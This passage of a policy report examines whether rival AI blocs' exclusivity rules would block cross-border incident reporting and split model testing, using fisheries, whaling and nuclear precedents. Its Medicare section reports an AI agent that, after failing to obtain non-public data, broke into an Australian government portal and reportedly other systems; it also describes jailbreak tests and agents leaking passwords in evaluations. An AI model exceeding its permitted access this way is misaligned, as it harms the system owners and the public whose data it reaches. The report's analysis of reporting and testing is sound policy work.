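The agreement also addresses clashes between bodies. States that set up a new body must agree how it will work with existing ones. A government that wants another international organisation to act on a stock should first consult the body that manages it. These duties are much weaker than a ban on joining more than one body, but they address the contradictions that worry supporters of exclusivity while letting states keep both memberships.

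Article 8 has worked less well in practice than on paper. The agreement does not define "real interest", and existing members have usually divided the catch already, so a newcomer may be admitted but get very little of it. *Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored fisheries bodies against recommended practice, and the lowest marks were for how they share out the catch, including what they offer new members. The agreement also binds only the nearly 100 states that have ratified it. China signed it in 1996 but did not ratify it in the decades that followed, although it accepted the rules of the bodies it joined.

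### Flag-hopping

A fisheries body's rules bind its member states and, through them, the ships on their registers, so an owner can avoid the rules by moving a ship to the flag of a country outside the body. This is forum shopping by companies, and it can take only some paperwork. The Antony had earlier flown the flags of Venezuela, Honduras, Panama, Belize and Indonesia, none of which has a seat on the Antarctic commission. COLTO describes toothfish operators who changed ships' names and ports of registration to avoid the catch documents.

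An exclusivity rule would not stop boats from reflagging to states that accept no duties. The better remedy is a number that stays with the hull through every change of name and flag. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, runs such a system. In November 2026, the Atlantic body was the only one of the five tuna bodies that did not require these numbers for all eligible boats, according to Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF's *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). An AI developer could similarly move a model to a data centre in a country with no reporting duties, and a permanent identifier for the model would help officials connect accidents in different places.

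### The swordfish dispute

In the 1990s Chile closed its ports to European boats that caught swordfish on the high seas next to its waters, because it thought they were undermining its efforts to conserve the stock. The EU challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that it broke trade rules on free transit. Chile then sought dispute settlement under the law of the sea, as the legislative tracking site Parltrack recounts. Each side had chosen the forum where its argument was strongest, and the two forums could have reached opposite conclusions. The EU also asked the law of the sea tribunal whether Chile's new conservation agreement with Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, negotiated without the EU, was lawful.

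Neither forum ruled on the swordfish dispute. Chile and the European Union reached a provisional deal in January 2001 and kept postponing the tribunal case until the judges closed it in December 2009, according to ITLOS's *Case concerning the Conservation and Sustainable Exploitation of Swordfish Stocks*. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 June 2010* (2010) contains the final settlement, in which the two sides agreed to exchange catch data, hold their fleets at existing levels and set up a joint scientific committee. European boats had to carry satellite tracking, and Chile opened three ports to those that followed the terms.

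The dispute shows that overlapping forums can be slow and confusing, since it took nine years to reach a final settlement over a stock that needed protection. But the overlap may also have encouraged a deal, because neither side could be sure which ruling would prevail. The outcome resembles Article 8 in that it gives access in exchange for data and compliance.

### The whaling split

The North Atlantic has a clearer case of two rival bodies. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling from 1986. Iceland and Norway objected, arguing that some whale stocks could support a hunt. Iceland left the commission in 1992, and that year it and Norway founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission with Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Members of the new body accept hunting in principle, which made it a more favorable forum for Iceland and Norway.

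A loophole in the older commission's own rules, not the new body, made it lawful for Norway and Iceland to hunt large whales. Norway had lodged a formal objection to the pause, so the pause never bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland rejoined the older commission in 2002 with a similar reservation and resumed in 2006. The new body gave the hunts some respectability and managed seals and small whales, which the older commission mostly leaves alone.

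Norway and Iceland both belong to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO). Their scientists count whales in joint surveys that NAMMCO coordinates and take the results to the IWC's scientific committee. A rule against belonging to both would probably have driven Norway out of the IWC, and perhaps kept Iceland from returning, without stopping either hunt. Other IWC members would then have had less access to data on the whales the two countries were catching. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

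### Did the fish recover?

Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly compared what 18 fisheries bodies, including the whaling commission, had promised with the state of the fish stocks they managed. The bodies scored an average of 57% for their promises. The 14 bodies with enough data averaged 49% for the state of their stocks. Of the 48 stocks assessed, 32 were depleted or overfished.

Gabrielle Carmine and colleagues repeated an earlier assessment in 2025, scoring 16 fisheries bodies on 100 questions about their practices, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025). The average score was 45.5 out of 100. Recent assessments of tuna alone are much more positive.

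| Assessment | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly | 48 stocks in 14 bodies, 2010 | 67% depleted or overfished |
| Carmine and colleagues, from Mongabay | Target stocks of 16 bodies, as of 2018 | 56% overexploited or collapsed |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, from the Japanese research centre JIRCAS | Tuna and similar species, 2021 | 87% of stocks sustainable |
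| ISSF's *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026) | 23 main tuna stocks | None overfished, 26% at an intermediate level |

These results differ partly because the studies cover different fish and use different methods. Carmine and colleagues used data from the research group Sea Around Us, which judges stocks largely by how far catches have fallen from their peak, so a strict new quota can make a stock look as if it has collapsed. ISSF relies on full scientific assessments, but its industry ties give it some incentive to report good news. Still, the improvement it reports is large. The share of the world's tuna catch that came from healthy stocks rose from 70% in 2011 to 97% in January 2026. MSC (2026), which runs a well-known sustainable seafood label, pointed out that the sustainable share of all assessed fish stocks worldwide fell from 64.5% to 62.4%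 between the UN's last two reports.

### Overlap or weak rules?

Weak catch limits explain the failures of tuna bodies better than overlapping membership does. In the 1990s and early 2000s, these bodies often allowed larger catches than scientists advised, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Science-based fisheries management works, UN report shows* (2025). For 2007, members of the Atlantic body set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for eastern bluefin tuna, although scientists had recommended about 15,000. They cut the limit to below 13,000 tonnes by 2011, and the stock recovered enough for them to raise it to about 40,000 tonnes for 2023. Southern bluefin also recovered, from about 5% of its unfished level to more than 20%, after members adopted a formula for setting quotas. The same governments sat in several tuna bodies before and after these changes, so overlap cannot explain both the decline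 and the recovery.

Maite Pons and colleagues similarly found, in a larger set of tuna and billfish stocks, that enforced limits on the total catch did more to rebuild overfished stocks than minimum sizes or closed seasons.

Two studies seem to contradict this. Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, and later Carmine's group, found no significant link between a body's score for its rules and the health of its fish stocks. The correlation in the earlier study was positive (0.45), but with only 14 bodies it could have been chance. A body may also adopt strict rules because its stocks are already in trouble. Georgetown University's *High Seas at Risk* reports Carmine's suggested reasons, which include bodies reacting too late and good policies hiding poor enforcement. The scores mostly measure which rules a body has adopted, not whether boats obey them.

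Her team did find five practices associated with healthier stocks, including cuts in the allowed catch after overfishing and bans on transferring fish between ships at sea. This is weak evidence by itself, because a test of 100 practices would produce about five such links by chance at the usual statistical threshold. The link for catch cuts is more believable because it agrees with what Pons found.

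*Management effectiveness of large pelagic fisheries in the high seas*, a study of the five tuna bodies, gives some support to the case for small blocs. Bodies with more members did less intensive research, management and enforcement. But they also tended to have poorer members and more, smaller boats, all of which make fisheries harder to manage, and five bodies are too few to separate these causes. The health of the stocks depended mostly on factors outside the bodies' control, such as the price of the fish and the age at which they breed. The study measured how many members each body had, not how many of them also belonged to other bodies.

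Shared members sometimes helped with enforcement. The Taiwanese boats had hidden their Atlantic bigeye by reporting it as catch from other oceans, which works only if nobody compares records across oceans. Japan was well placed to notice because it bought much of the tuna and belonged to both the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean bodies.

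## Would an exclusivity rule stop AI incident reports from crossing blocs?

An exclusivity rule would cut few existing links for sharing AI incident reports. Governments usually learn of an AI accident from the press or the company responsible, if they learn of it at all, and there is no public sign that either Pax Silica or WAICO passes on reports. Japan caught Taiwan's false tuna reports by comparing catch records from two oceans, but governments have no such pool of records for AI accidents. An exclusivity rule could do more harm if it came with secrecy rules that covered warnings as well as technology, or if it made governments afraid to report.

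### How reports travel now

| Route | Who reports | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Any government or body that adopts it | Harm and near-harm, under 29 headings | No deadline |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, because software collects news stories | Whatever the press has covered | After publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell them in the EU | Serious harm | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
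| EU code of practice, most powerful models | Developers that signed it | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Company disclosure | The developer | Whatever it chooses | When it chooses |

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has done the most to give governments a common vocabulary for AI incidents. It counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of human rights. If the event could plausibly have led to harm but did not, it is a hazard. The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025, and anyone who uses it must fill in seven of its 29 headings. The framework is well designed, but no government has to use it, and for now few officials have reason to.

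The OECD's monitor is open to everyone, so an official in Beijing can read the same entries as one in Canberra, and neither bloc could easily stop that. Its weakness is that it depends on journalists, and an accident that a company keeps to itself never appears.

China does not belong to the OECD, but the OECD has run its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on AI since 2024. That work could therefore reach Serbia, a WAICO signatory, without going through either bloc.

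The EU's reporting duties are the only ones in the table with legal force, and they depend on where a company sells, so a Chinese developer that offers a high-risk system in Europe has the same duty as an American one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The European Commission has also proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk systems, so that part of the scheme may produce few reports for some time.

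EU reports go to European authorities, who have no general duty to warn countries outside the EU. The Act lets them exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. A European official might sign such an agreement with Japan fairly easily, but an exclusivity rule could make one with Kazakhstan look disloyal, even if Kazakhstan protected the information well.

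California and China also require incident reports without giving foreign victims a right to see them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities.

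### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

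| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and takes public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
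| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the UN General Assembly | 96 |

The breach did little damage. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the company said publicly that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of its released products. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent had also got into three other systems.

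Australia should have heard as quickly as any partner of the United States. Both countries are founding members of Pax Silica and belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Yet Australia first heard from OpenAI, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and no American agency appears in the timeline before that.

The case is good evidence that bloc membership doesn't by itself lead to incident sharing. It's weaker evidence against a bloc that takes sharing seriously, because Pax Silica has never asked its members or their companies to report anything. A supporter of exclusivity could fairly say that the bloc failed because it had no reporting duty, and that it should adopt one.

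Such a duty would have shortened only the middle of the delay. With a 15-day deadline running from 12 August, Australia would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With the EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, it would have known by 17 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach or the nine days the news took to move up through the Australian government. OpenAI found the breach by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so better monitoring inside the company would have saved more time than any treaty.

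An exclusivity rule would not have shortened the delay by even a day. Australia had not joined WAICO, and whether it was allowed to join did not affect when an American company checked its logs or whom it emailed.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a novel incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and that it strengthen direct ties with developers, because they see the most of what their models do.

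The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans legislation for 2027. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not notify it quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A national duty to notify could cover Chinese and American developers alike. If many governments adopted one, each would learn of the accidents that affected it without having to belong to a bloc, although a small country might struggle to enforce the duty against a foreign company.

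OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) contains an apology and an offer to work with the country on how developers and governments disclose such incidents. The news crossed between the blocs within days of becoming public. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the apology the day after OpenAI published it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Officials from China and the United States, which lead the two blocs, discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a direct communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

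The White House and the Chinese State Council both promised an AI safety channel and said the next exchange would take place in or by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The clearest difference between their announcements is that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and the State Council of AI, even though the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In the same talks, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

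On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But no official has publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would answer a call, or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) made this point a week later, on the eve of the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen.

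After that meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes no comment from him about the incident channel. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working, that anyone had used it, or that the dialogue had held its November session. The two governments could keep an alert secret, so the channel may have been used without any announcement.

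A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers, and earlier crises suggest that governments tend to be less willing to answer when relations are worst. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled to reach anyone in Beijing by phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

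The agreement is hard to reconcile with the State Department's draft letter. Washington wants to hear from Beijing about AI accidents and is willing to discuss testing methods, but the letter would stop U.S. partners from joining a group that Beijing leads. In the same week that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, Bessent said the understanding on weapons had "nothing to do with competition". If the United States can restrict chips and still talk about accidents, Kazakhstan could presumably supply minerals to one side and attend the other's training courses.

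A government can attend a meeting about accidents without sharing anyone's secrets. A defender of the letter could argue that WAICO's joint research could leak secrets, whereas the two powers talk through a few officials who know exactly what they are disclosing, but that objection doesn't apply to meetings about accidents.

The channel also leaves out other countries, and neither government has promised to pass on what it hears. Suppose both blocs became exclusive and an accident in a Southeast Asian state that had joined WAICO threatened the Philippines, which has not joined. The news might have to go through Beijing and then Washington to reach Manila. If officials at each of the three steps passed on 70% of reports, only about a third would arrive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Neighbours can avoid this by phoning each other directly, which the draft letter does not forbid.

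### What nuclear operators and governments did after Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents are the best-known case of rival alliances agreeing to warn each other. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats began asking questions in Moscow. The Soviet government made its first public announcement, a short one, that evening.

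Negotiators in Vienna then drafted a treaty in about four weeks. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. If an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the state where it happened must "forthwith" notify countries that might be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the accident's nature, time and place, and any data that would help others limit the harm.

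Three years later the companies and ministries that run power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It has had regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Operators share reports of faults and near misses, and teams of engineers from other countries inspect members' plants. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, still existed then, so engineers from opposed alliances were reading about each other's mistakes.

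This was possible partly because Chernobyl had shown that a government could not hide a large release for long, since its neighbours' instruments would detect it. Concealment was likely to fail, so governments gave up little by accepting a duty to report. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted to repair his country's reputation, and Western power companies feared that another accident, even abroad, would turn voters against reactors.

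It also helped that the United States and the Soviet Union had both belonged to the IAEA since 1957, so nobody had to set up a forum during the crisis. Its Swedish director general, Hans Blix, flew over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in a helicopter within two weeks of the explosion. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account of the accident. Neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact had asked its members to leave the IAEA or avoid its meetings.

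Negotiators also kept the convention's duties modest. Governments do not have to share reactor designs, and they can mark information as confidential. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do it. WANO keeps its inspection findings private, which makes operators more candid but prevents the public from seeing which plants did badly.

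The arrangements also failed at these limits in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none said the release was theirs. In 2019 a large international team of scientists concluded that it had probably come from Mayak, a nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals. The Russian authorities have denied this. The convention sets no penalty for not reporting, and each state decides for itself whether a release is serious enough to report.

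Military secrecy caused another gap in reporting. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Soon after, several Russian radiation monitors stopped sending data to the international body that watches for nuclear tests, and Russian officials said sharing the data was voluntary.

A rival government that learns of an accident may not warn the public. A tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in 1957, and Soviet officials kept it secret. The CIA had reports of the accident within a few years but did not publicise them. Any scheme that depends on two rival governments to inform everyone else has this weakness.

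The arrangements have nonetheless survived worse relations than those between the United States and China today. Russia and Ukraine both remain in the IAEA, which has kept staff at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power station since September 2022.

An AI accident gives off no radiation that other countries could detect. Services Australia did not know its portal had been breached until OpenAI wrote to it, and a government that wanted to hide an accident in a domestic laboratory would have a far better chance than the Soviet Union had. The nuclear case shows quite clearly that membership of a hostile alliance need not stop a state from reporting accidents, but it gives much less reason to expect that states will report accidents nobody else can see.

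### How a ban could block reports

The most direct barrier to sharing incident reports would be legal. The State Department's draft covers membership and would not forbid anyone to send a warning, but rules against leaks often accompany efforts to separate rival technologies, and they have interrupted security cooperation before. In 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide network through which companies and governments share details of cyberattacks, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions. Telephone networks in many countries use Huawei's equipment, so flaws in its products matter well beyond China.

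Export controls on hacking tools had a similar effect. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western states that coordinates such controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". Security researchers complained that the wording also covered the information they sent abroad to get flaws fixed, and in 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. In 2017 the members solved the problem by adding a few sentences that exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, who have promised to prevent leaks of sensitive know-how, could write the same exemption before their working groups draft any detailed rules.

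Since 2021, China's own rules have prohibited researchers from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations, except the company that makes the product. This legal barrier exists without any exclusivity rule, so letting states belong to both blocs would not remove it.

Fear of punishment could also stop companies from sending reports across blocs, even where the law allows it. In November 2021 Alibaba's cloud division found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, open-source software that runs on millions of computers, and told the foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice, and it let people everywhere start on repairs. China's industry ministry then suspended a cooperation agreement with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

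Governments can be penalised for reporting problems openly. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries closed their borders to travellers from southern Africa within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its ability to detect the virus. South Africa had reported the variant anyway, so the case doesn't show that such penalties deter reporting, but it may have made other governments more reluctant to report.

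An exclusivity rule could make officials in third states afraid to pass on incident reports. Suppose an official whose country was quietly considering joining WAICO learned from Chinese contacts about a fault in a widely used model. Warning Washington would reveal those contacts, and a vague ban on "duplicative initiatives" would leave the official unsure whether that was safe. This risk is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from other fields. No such case involving AI is on record, and the draft letter may never have been sent.

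The same problem would affect a better-designed bloc that made access to chips depend on safety. A member that lost its chips whenever it had an accident would have a strong reason to hide accidents, so the bloc would have to penalize concealment instead. American aviation regulators recognized this in the 1970s, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian reviewers recommended that the government consider similar protection for people who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use information that companies volunteer after a cyberattack.

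A ban would also remove shared members that could act as go-betweens. The evidence on this point is the thinnest, since Kazakhstan is the only known dual member and there is no public sign that it has relayed an incident report. Japan's part in the tuna case shows that shared members can be useful. In the nuclear case, the go-betweens were neutral Sweden and a UN agency, neither of which belonged to both alliances. States outside both blocs could play the same role for AI, and the draft letter would put no pressure on them.

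Some networks already have members from both blocs. The national computer emergency teams of China, Japan, Australia and Taiwan all belong to APCERT, a regional group whose members help each other respond to cyberattacks and hold joint exercises. Teams like these would probably see many AI accidents first, because an AI agent that breaks into a foreign server looks much like a human hacker to the server's operators. An exclusivity rule would do little harm if Washington left such networks alone, and much more if it regarded them as rival initiatives.

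### What a trusted group could share

The best argument for a closed group is still that its members could share secret details, such as how the agent got into the Medicare portal. Small groups of allies already share such material. In May 2023 the Five Eyes agencies jointly described how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had hidden inside American infrastructure. Although the alliance began in secret, it published the advisory openly, with technical detail that defenders anywhere could use.

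The Five Eyes alliance is good evidence for trusted channels, but it offers little support for exclusivity. Two of its members, Australia and New Zealand, belong to a trade agreement with China, and the alliance has not made them leave it. It protects secrets by controlling who sees each document, which is more precise than controlling which other organisations a member may join.

In March 2019 the US ambassador to Germany warned that the United States might share less intelligence if Germany let Huawei help build its 5G mobile network. Germany did not ban the company, and there is no public sign that intelligence sharing fell much. Britain gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020 despite similar American warnings, and stayed in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It reversed the decision that July, after new American sanctions made Huawei's supply of chips unreliable. These threats seem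 to have persuaded neither government, perhaps because both knew that the United States also relied on the intelligence they sent back.

A weaker partner has less protection. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing its government to negotiate with Russia. If a third state relied on an exclusive AI bloc as its main source of warnings about dangerous models, the bloc's leader could similarly interrupt them during an unrelated dispute. The state would also have given up its place in the other group, which might have warned it instead.

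## Would an exclusivity rule split the way AI models are tested?

A warning about a dangerous model is of little use to a government that doesn't trust the test behind it. American-led and Chinese testers already work mostly apart, and an exclusivity rule could make that gap harder to close if it discouraged the few states and researchers that deal with both sides. A complete split is unlikely because testers publish most of their methods, and companies in the American bloc use many Chinese models, which need testing.

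### Why shared methods matter

Anyone who tests a model has to choose the tasks, the wording of the instructions, the model's settings and a way to score the answers. Testers often use a second AI model to score them when there are thousands to read.

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 risky tasks, and it behaves safely in 46 of them. Human reviewers at one institute report a score of 46%. The other institute uses an AI judge that wrongly passes 20 unsafe answers and wrongly fails five safe ones, so it reports 61%. If a bloc required a score of 50% before it supplied chips to a country, the choice of judge would decide whether that country got them. Officials in a rival bloc would have reason to distrust whichever score hurt their side.

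### The international testing network

Governments do most of their joint work on AI testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US government founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took its new name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

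The members have published three joint exercises, starting with a small pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second tested whether a model that handles harmful requests safely in English also does so in other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, up to 700 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Native speakers at the members' institutes then checked the answers.

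On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed the answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

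Even friendly governments could not always use the same test. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

The members also divided up a test of hacking skills, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France contributed its own test, Britain ran 130,000 attempts at it on Mistral Large, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Agreeing on prompts and settings beforehand saved time because nobody had to work out later whether two results were comparable.

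### What happened when members tested agents

The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and that Britain led those on hacking. In the fraud and leak tests, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it.

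| Measure | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |
| Lowest and highest pass rate by language | About 33% to 57% | About 14% to 35% |

These rates are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, but some of the failures came from incompetence. An agent failed if it leaked a password, but also if it could not operate its tools on a harmless but ambiguous task. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable model might therefore score better without being more careful.

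The sample was also small. If two institutes each drew their own 156 tasks of equal difficulty, chance alone could easily put their scores for the same model five points apart, and occasionally more than ten. Seah and colleagues treat the numbers as indicative and say the aim was to learn how to test agents.

The AI judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the humans. So a raw score from an American judge could be higher or lower than one from a Chinese judge.

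Members did not share the work equally. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) checked the published reports for what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests too, but the reports record none by Canada or Kenya. Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give a country the means to repeat it. They also warn that the reports may leave out some of what members did, and that Canada may have chosen its role.

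The United States sat out the agent exercise but then hosted the San Diego meeting, so it had not abandoned the network. Its absence does show how loose the arrangement is. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises. Smaller groups have continued joint testing, and Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers a test the institute ran with its South Korean counterpart.

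### The guidance published in Seoul

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is written for independent testers.

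It advises testers to always score every model's answers in the same way, but says they may adapt the instructions to each model, since a badly suited prompt can hide what a model is able to do. To stop testers from tailoring prompts to the questions that count, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the reported result. Testers should also record the model's version, settings and host. The host matters because two companies can serve the same model with different abilities.

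The guidance mostly covers tests that measure what a model can do and use another program to score its answers. It leaves out jailbreaking, agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. These omissions include many of the tests that matter most for safety. The members plan to work on agents next.

The guidance is public, as are the prompts from the multilingual exercise and the software that ran them. A Chinese institute could read the guidance and repeat the exercise without joining anything.

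### Which bloc the members belong to

| Network member | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration | On SESEC's list of WAICO signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes, as founders | No |
| European Union | Yes, in June 2026 | No |
| France | Only through the EU | No |
| Canada | No, but it took part in the launch as a guest | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes |

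Germany, Italy and several other EU countries also signed the Declaration individually, but France did not. Seven of the network's ten members therefore belong to Pax Silica, and SESEC lists Kenya among the first WAICO signatories.

The network was working on shared methods more than a year before Pax Silica existed. It is selective about its members but has no known rule about what else they may join. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and in November Adan and colleagues still described Kenya as the network's only African member. A like-minded group can therefore write good testing methods without an exclusivity rule, but outsiders may still refuse to adopt them.

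American officials may make that refusal more likely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the reasons the United States takes part. A Chinese official who read that would have grounds to treat the methods as a product of the rival bloc, however sound they were.

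Kenya has the most to lose if Washington ever extends exclusivity to testing. WAICO offers it training, and the network gives it a say in what testers look for. If Kenya had to choose between them and left the network, the other members would lose their source of Kiswahili expertise. Tanzania, the obvious substitute, has also signed the WAICO agreement.

Members can partly cover such gaps with residents who speak the language. Canada reviewed the answers in Farsi and Cantonese, although most Cantonese speakers live in China. But its reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which may differ from those of a user in Guangzhou. In the agent exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No member had India's knowledge of Telugu and Hindi, and Kenya had no control over how the judges were designed.

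### Chinese testing

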